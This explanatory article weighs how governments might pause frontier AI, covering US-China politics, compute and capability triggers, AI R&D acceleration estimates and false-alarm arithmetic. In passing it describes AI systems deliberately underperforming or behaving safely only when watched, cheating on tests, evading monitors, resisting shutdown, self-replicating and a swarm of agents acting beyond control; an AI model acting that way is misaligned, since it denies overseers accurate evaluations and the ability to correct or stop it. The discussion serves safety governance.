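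Trump has rejected going further. The day after the White House announced the channel, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). A few days later he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies and again turned down joint safety work with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

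At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump also said the two leaders had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

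Xi's language is more favourable to a joint stop than Trump's, but China risks little by using it while the US is refusing one. Xi's words don't show that China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

Chinese commentary on a pause is sceptical. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) suggests that the company's June proposal had a lot to do with its coming share sale. It also raises the serious objections that no independent body exists to verify a pause and that developers would probably release several generations of models while governments negotiated. In May the Pentagon had also agreed with eight technology companies to run their AI on classified networks, which foreign inspectors would struggle to enter.

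Fudan University argues that nuclear weapons are easier to verify than AI because they need missile silos and other large facilities, while companies can train AI covertly in private data centres. Large data centres are easier to verify than this suggests, but the work inside them and new methods are hard to verify, as Fudan says. Fudan isn't the Chinese government, and it doesn't oppose cooperation in general. An earlier commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for working with the US on AI promising.

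Suspicion about motives may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Trump says people who want to slow down are trying to stop America because it is ahead. Whichever government proposes a halt first can therefore expect the other to see the proposal as a trick or an admission of weakness.

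### What a coalition could do without everyone

Not every country has to sign. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in a later post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop most outsiders from building frontier AI. The coalition would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chip-making machines, and check that they weren't renting forbidden computing power from members. It could also ban imports of their AI services and forbid its citizens to help them, even abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

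This would work well against a country with few chips, but slowly, if at all, against one that already has many. The post predicts that outsiders' chips will wear out, but at the 9% annual failure rate that Meta found, half would still be running after seven years. By then, if methods kept improving threefold each year, each surviving chip could do the work of about 2,000 chips today. The coalition's ban on research would have to be very effective to prevent that.

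A US-led coalition without China would be a weak basis for a halt. It could tighten existing export controls, but China would keep the chips it has and continue to make more of its own. If American companies stopped, the coalition would slow China but not prevent it from taking the lead.

A coalition that included both the US and China would be in a much better position. The two countries have received about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and the coalition would control nearly all new supply. But the remaining 18% is still roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, and a developer who could link a tenth of that together could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. The coalition would therefore most urgently need to recruit the countries with the largest data centres next, even those that have never produced a leading AI model.

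## Which events or measurements should trigger a stop?

Published proposals base triggers on six things: how much compute goes into a model, what the model can do, how much AI speeds up AI research, whether the developer can show that its safeguards are good enough, accidents, and hostile acts by others. None of these is both early and reliable, so a government would probably need more than one trigger.

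### Training compute

A limit on training compute can take effect before a model exists, because the developer knows in advance how many chips it will use and for how long. Such a limit is also easy to write into law. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of compute thresholds as high and that of capability thresholds as medium.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, but most other proposals use compute only to decide which companies must follow the rules. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt universities and start-ups, but also any small company that found a cheap way to train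 a dangerous model.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which is weaker, and a fixed limit will miss more of the capable models as training methods improve. For this reason, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute thresholds as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and Anthropic wants to eventually replace them with capability thresholds. A compute limit makes more sense as a reason to stop if, like MIRI, you think nobody can tell how much training is safe.

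### Dangerous abilities

Most companies watch for particular abilities. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The companies' own frameworks cover many of these areas but set different thresholds. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy and risk report of 2026.

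| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("critical" level) | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
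| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with modest resources enough to cause severe extra harm | Helps with major attacks enough to cause severe extra harm | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, or helps expert teams make new ones | Not among its core threats | Roughly doubles the pace of progress |

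Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company usually has to add safeguards rather than stop development. OpenAI's framework goes furthest, saying the company will halt development of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, work that met stricter security rules continued.

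None of the three companies uses self-replication as a separate threshold. The clearest support for doing so comes from a statement that Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued in Beijing in March 2024. They wanted a ban on any AI system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Self-replication deserves a separate trigger because a shutdown order is much less effective once copies are running on other people's computers.

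Capability thresholds can catch a dangerous model regardless of how its developer built it. But the model has to exist before anyone can test it, and evaluators find only the capabilities they test for. Tests can also miss what many agents do together. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents divided up the work, and testing a single agent would not have revealed that coordination.

### AI that speeds up AI research

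Unlike the other warning signs, AI R&D automation isn't harmful in itself, but it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its highest threshold for this automation at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was a rise of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35) in a year.

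People use "acceleration" for two different quantities. One compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so companies estimate it, partly by asking their staff. The other compares how fast models improve now with how fast they used to, which evaluators can calculate from test scores:

acceleration = points gained per year now ÷ points gained per year before

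If a company's best models used to gain 15 points a year on some index and now gain 30, the acceleration is 2.

Anthropic used the first quantity in its August 2026 risk report. It said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was a speedup just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

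METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the second quantity. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. That may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

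Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the change. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress would have been about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help alone. Whether AI has "doubled" progress therefore depends on what people count. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

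In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A 1.9-fold acceleration is close to Anthropic's factor of two but far below OpenAI's factor of five. The companies also measure from different starting points. An industry-wide trigger would need one number and one baseline. Otherwise, one company could have to stop while its competitor could continue on the same evidence.

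IFP supports having officials specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Above the threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to getting existing AI to more people. IFP leaves the numbers to later analysis and accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It also warns that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, so a trigger based on the share of work that AI does could raise a false alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more worried and thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

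### A missing safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. A safety-case trigger stops development if outside auditors don't find that argument convincing. Amodei backs a version in which the government could block both training and use. The developer has the burden of proof, so this trigger can stop a model even when nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

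A strict rule can also stop a model that is fairly safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. A strict rule would have stopped Anthropic then, though METR later agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low. Letting an unsafe model continue is a more serious mistake. A developer can present a persuasive case that is wrong, particularly if a safeguard has failed without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the company's report, points out that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests.

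### Incidents

Using an incident as a trigger requires no forecasting, and a disaster can persuade people who aren't persuaded by test scores. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets its damage threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine other kinds of crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response. They want states to agree on red lines before a crisis, and point out that Chernobyl led to international nuclear safety rules.

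The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost little, so a trigger based only on damage would not have caused a stop. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. Near misses should therefore count as triggers, as evading a monitor or resisting shutdown would under the Kill Switch Act. But it is hard to decide which near misses should count. A rule against any unauthorised access would have stopped both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and would have given every company a reason to test less or report less.

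### Theft and secret projects

Some triggers depend on what other people do. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer's safeguards no longer matter for that copy. The reason to stop would be that the next model would probably be stolen too. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites the fact that outsiders got into Anthropic's systems as evidence that AI companies can't yet protect their work.

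A rival's secret project is harder to use as a trigger because it could justify opposite responses. A government might sabotage the project, as MIRI's treaty would allow, or let its own companies resume development. Lifland favours an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Any agreement on a stop should specify which response a secret project calls for.

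### Why Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps

In September 2026 Amodei suggested two ways to pace frontier AI development: capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a cap covers all of a company's capabilities research, not just one training run, and applies continuously without needing a trigger.

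By November, Amodei preferred capability thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge. According to Parekh, he preferred them because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows companies down. A company would have to stop only if it lacked good safeguards. That is an advantage, but it also suits a company that considers its own safeguards among the best.

The best-known defenders of caps are at the AI Futures Project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, let auditors check, and then move most of their capabilities research compute to other uses. In one example, the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. A cap could therefore free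 chips for safety work as well as slow companies down. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI self-improvement, by a year.

Westover makes several objections to waiting for a missing safety case:

- Nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve.
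- Stopping only at the threshold is like braking at the edge of a cliff. The brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.
- Thieves can take the methods behind a model even if the company never uses it.
- Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now has already paid a price.

Westover also accepts that safety cases could stop development for too long. His alternatives include banning the use of any model less than six months old in AI research, or limiting compute for AI R&D to 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

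Caps have their own problems. A 15% cap allows faster progress as methods improve, and a company could do forbidden research on chips that auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026) replies in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research, including the waiting period that Amodei supports, needs the same checks on compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the limits on compute to match.

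Combining a cap with measurements of what models can do seems better than using either alone. Auditors could enforce the cap before anyone knows how to prove a model safe, but only the measurements would show when to tighten or lift it.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes shared safety standards, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

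Each company now sets its own thresholds, which describe particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's new proposal would set common limits for all companies, based on general ability. It could therefore catch a model that was far more intelligent than people but passed every test for a known danger. The proposal is weak on enforcement because, as Parekh points out, OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or way to make anyone comply.

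Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reports that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and considers the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model typically gives the correct next word or part of a word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. The score takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. But language models have predicted text better than people for years, so outperforming people can't be the limit, and a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can hack a power grid.

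### Which trigger suits which lever?

A slow lever needs an early trigger, and fast progress makes the difference large. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that continues:

time horizon when someone must pull the lever = dangerous time horizon ÷ 2^(months the lever takes ÷ 3.6)

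Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. An embargo on EUV machines takes about a year to affect chip supply, so governments would have to impose it at about 17 hours, which public models have already passed. A cut in high-bandwidth memory takes about ten weeks, so governments could wait until about 107 hours. If a shutdown order worked within a day, they could wait until just before 167 hours. These figures don't include any time for debating the decision.

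| Trigger | When it appears | Levers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Large planned training run | Before the model exists | Inspection, or refusing permission for the run |
| Faster AI research | Possibly a year or more before the danger, though nobody knows | Chip embargo, compute cap, waiting period |
| Dangerous ability | After at least some training, often before release | Order to suspend that model and its successors |
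| Missing safety case | Before training or internal use | Refusing permission to continue |
| Serious incident | During or after the harm | Shutting down data centres |
| Stolen weights | Usually after the theft | Stopping new training until security improves |
| Rival's secret project | Unpredictable | Inspections, sanctions, possibly sabotage |

After a serious incident, a chip embargo could still limit what companies built next.

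### An example with three alert levels

A government could combine the triggers by escalating its response as the evidence gets stronger, but any thresholds it chose would be partly arbitrary. For example, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To derive that threshold, ptd compares the $700 billion cost of Chernobyl with the $3–6 billion cost of what may be the most damaging AI attack so far, and assumes that the danger doubles every five points. A disaster the size of Chernobyl is then a little over seven doublings, or about 36 points, above GPT-6 Astra's score of 169. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified.

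The following scheme is illustrative too.

| Level | Sign | Response | Condition for standing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Two independent teams find that a leading company's models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as in 2024–25 | Verified reports on compute use, a 90-day wait before new models help with AI research, and no deliveries of new EUV machines | Outside evaluators accept a safety case for using the newest models in AI research |
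| 2. Alarm | The acceleration reaches 3, or a model reaches a critical ability without an accepted safety case | A 15% cap on compute for capabilities research at every frontier company, and no new AI chips | New safeguards withstand outside attacks for three months |
| 3. Emergency | An AI system keeps running outside its operator's control, or thieves take the weights of a model with a critical ability | All frontier training and automated AI research stop within 24 hours, while older models keep serving customers | Investigators establish the cause, and evaluators confirm that it can't easily happen again; level 2 then applies for at least 90 days |

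The three levels, the pairing of signs with responses, the figures of 1.5 and 3, and the conditions for standing down are invented. METR's way of measuring acceleration, OpenAI's critical level, the 90-day wait, and the 15% cap come from real policies or proposals. No government has adopted anything like the whole scheme.

By METR's estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would already have met half of the level 1 condition in November 2026, and a second team would have had to confirm it. Most of the level 1 response is mild. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The ban on new EUV machines is much harsher and would rest on the weakest evidence in the scheme, but if it were left until level 2, it would probably come too late to matter.

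No level ends just because the sign that triggered it goes away. A cap on research should itself slow progress, so a government that lifted the cap as soon as the acceleration fell below 3 might quickly have to impose it again.

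## Why is it hard to know when the threshold has been reached?

A government can write a trigger into law and still not know when AI has met it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event would make everyone agree that human-level general AI was close.

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to answer a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

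Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so leaving the building isn't embarrassing.

Advances in AI are ambiguous evidence that the threshold is near, because sceptics can explain away any impressive result by saying that the task was easier than people had thought. They have often been right. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it mostly showed that a computer could play chess without being good at much else. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as proposed signs of imminent general AI. AI has now done all of them, and none produced general agreement that general AI was imminent.

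Experts at the centre of a field can also miss the signs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. The Hugging Face incident alarmed more than a thousand AI company employees enough to sign a public statement. The companies paused some of their own training, but no government ordered anyone to stop. Amodei considered the incident very serious but admitted that it was easy to dismiss because it did so little damage or looked like one company's mistake.

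Fear of looking foolish explains much less of this difficulty than it did in 2017, because people now make alarming forecasts in public. They disagree about what the evidence means. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems might take over within 6–12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz was alarmed too, but thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

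One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced fire drills at school since childhood. If so, even a somewhat arbitrary milestone could work as an alarm, as long as governments chose it in advance and rehearsed the response.

### A threshold chosen in advance

Anthropic chose a milestone in advance, though without the rehearsal. Its July 2026 policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" by two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

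In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report of the same week that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. METR's estimate of 1.9 is so close to two, and so uncertain, that we can't tell from the public figures whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

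Cotra also argues that "twice as fast" hides a much larger change inside the company. If compute grows no faster than before and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' time matter equally in finding better methods, then:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in research labour)

Research labour would then have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra guesses about ten times for late 2026, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate about 12 times.

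The staff's answer seems to confirm the calculation, but surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. METR had previously found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Better measurement wouldn't settle the matter either. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study of the "significant disagreement" over what measurements of automated research imply. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the November findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this will lead to runaway progress. Davidson reasons that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large acceleration, though the shortage could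 still appear later.

The evidence also arrived late. METR dates the start of the faster progress to October 2025. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the change began, even though it had far better access than any regulator has.

### Why outsiders see it last

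The most capable models spend months inside the companies before anyone else can use them. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic released Mythos. That argument fails if you include Anthropic's unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

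A trigger that depends on public models will trip late. Even when outsiders get access to a company's internal information, the public may learn little. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The companies also get more out of their models than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That is a loose guess, but even if the advantage were much smaller, a test using an ordinary user's compute would understate what the model can do for its owner.

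### Tests set a floor

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may only have had the wrong tools, instructions or amount of time. A failed test therefore can't show that a model is safe, though companies often have to treat it as if it does.

A model's test results depend partly on the software used to run the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its software, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Chance explains some of this, but o3 did significantly better under the old software. A developer can also raise a model's abilities after the test by giving it better tools, without any new training, so a model that was below a threshold when tested may later be above it.

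A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. It could hide an ability that would get it restricted, or act safely only while it thinks someone is watching. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had another AI read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review also found many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more able than it is. The method works only as long as a model writes down what it is actually doing, and METR expected that extending it to stronger models would take considerable work.

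### Running out of hard tasks

Evaluators need tasks that the best models fail. If a model passes every task, evaluators can't tell how far its abilities exceed the test. In January 2026, METR's set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimates soon became very imprecise. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. If a law had required a stop at 24 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model had reached that threshold.

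In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the January forecast, but the comparison is unreliable because they used a new set with longer tasks.

Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. That is little money for an AI company, but the work also takes months, and the models improve in the meantime.

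The tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. METR's November tests included some tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

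Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI models do much worse at real work than on tests. Extrapolating from test scores suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI reports for work inside the company, which would be about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the gap to 33-fold. Critics reply that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but it would be hard to explain a 33-fold gap this way.

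How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that is poor at messy office work may be slow to take over AI research, but it could still be excellent at hacking, where a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked.

### How far below the danger must the trigger be?

A trigger has to allow for the time evaluators take to confirm a warning sign, the time governments take to decide how to respond, and the time the lever takes to work. Suppose that evaluators need four months, governments need three and a half, and the lever is cutting off deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which takes about two and a half months to affect data centres. The total delay is ten months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(10 ÷ 3.6), or about 6.9, in that time, so the trigger has to be set at about a seventh of the dangerous level. If that level is one working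 month, or 167 hours, the trigger has to be about 24 hours, which public models have already passed.

With a response that takes one month in total, growth is only 1.2-fold, and the trigger could wait until about 138 hours.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time. METR estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but its January estimate for models since 2024 was 2.9 months (89 days). The last row assumes that detection takes 13 months, as it did for the acceleration at Anthropic.

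| Total delay | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10 months | 2.7-fold | 6.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 19 months | 6.6-fold | 39-fold | about 90-fold |

With a 39-fold margin, the trigger for a danger that arises at 167 hours would have to be set at 4.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in late 2025, by METR's central estimate.

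Three and a half months is also optimistic for a decision that involves several governments. In June Anthropic pointed out that earlier arms-control regimes "took decades to build" (quoted in Gordon Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). Governments could decide within months only if they had negotiated nearly everything beforehand.

The extrapolation could fail because the trend might slow down. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share quickly. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. The trend might also speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

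Estimates of AI systems' current time horizons are less certain than estimates of how fast those horizons are growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current growth rate, the estimated date of reaching the threshold could therefore be off by more than four months either way, which is longer than the whole decision phase in the example.

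A deeper problem is that equal increases in time horizon don't represent equal increases in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A sevenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model seven times as dangerous, and nobody knows whether 167 hours is close to the right threshold for danger. The calculation is most useful for comparing fast and slow responses, and shouldn't be used to set the date of a stop.

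### When is a false alarm worth the cost?

Nobody can be sure that a warning sign is right, so a government has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the probability that stopping would avert a catastrophe. Let C be the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless, and L the net loss from failing to stop when it would have helped, meaning the harm minus what the stop would have cost. Stopping is worthwhile when its expected benefit is larger than its expected cost:

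p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless stop costs $1 trillion and failing to make a necessary one loses $19 trillion, stopping is justified when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. The harm from a needless stop includes more than lost money. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a stop that delays medical research would cause other families similar losses.

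Now take a warning sign that is fairly good by the standards of medical screening. It appears in 90% of cases where the danger is real (its sensitivity) and in 5% of cases where it isn't (its false-alarm rate). Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general. In 1,000 models:

- 20 are dangerous, and the sign appears for 18 of them.
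- 980 are not dangerous, and the sign appears for 49 of them.

The sign appears 67 times and is right 18 times, or about 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

The test is rarely wrong about a harmless model, but harmless models are so much more common that most alarms are false. Stopping would still be right, because 27% is far above the 5% bar. With these numbers, stopping is worthwhile whenever L is more than about 2.7 times C. If a stop prevents the catastrophe only half the time, *p* falls to 13%, and L must be at least 6.4 times C.

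The sign doesn't change everyone's decision about whether to stop. When it fails to appear, the model still has about a 1 in 470 chance of being dangerous. People who think a dangerous model would do more than 470 times as much harm as a stop, as those who expect human extinction usually do, should want to stop without waiting for the sign. Anyone who puts the ratio below 2.7 shouldn't stop even after an alarm. Better tests can only change the minds of people whose estimates fall between these two ratios.

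People's starting beliefs matter as much as the sign itself. Someone who began by thinking that 10% of new models were dangerous would be 67% sure after the alarm that the model was dangerous, while someone who began at 0.1% would be less than 2% sure, even if they agreed completely about the test result. This is probably part of why METR's report frightened some readers and left others unmoved.

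A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If two tests of this quality must both give a warning before it counts, the warning is right about 87% of the time, but they miss 19% of the dangerous models, compared with 10% for one test. In practice the errors often aren't independent. METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's version of the same index, so a flaw in it would mislead both.

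The calculation's biggest weakness is that nobody can measure the error rates. Doctors learn how often a screening test is wrong by following thousands of patients, but we can observe AI development on only one Earth. Yudkowsky made this point about Go, noting that we would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn what a computer's victory tells us about general AI.

### What happens after several false alarms

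At the rates in the example, governments would order nearly three needless stops for every justified one. People would be less willing to obey the next order, and companies would have good evidence for fighting it in court. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false.

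Warnings about AI have arguably begun to lose credibility in this way. After the 2023 letter calling for a pause, companies built many systems stronger than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. The signatories can fairly answer that they were warning about a risk, which can be real even if the harm doesn't happen, but this is unlikely to persuade a government deciding whether to believe the next warning.

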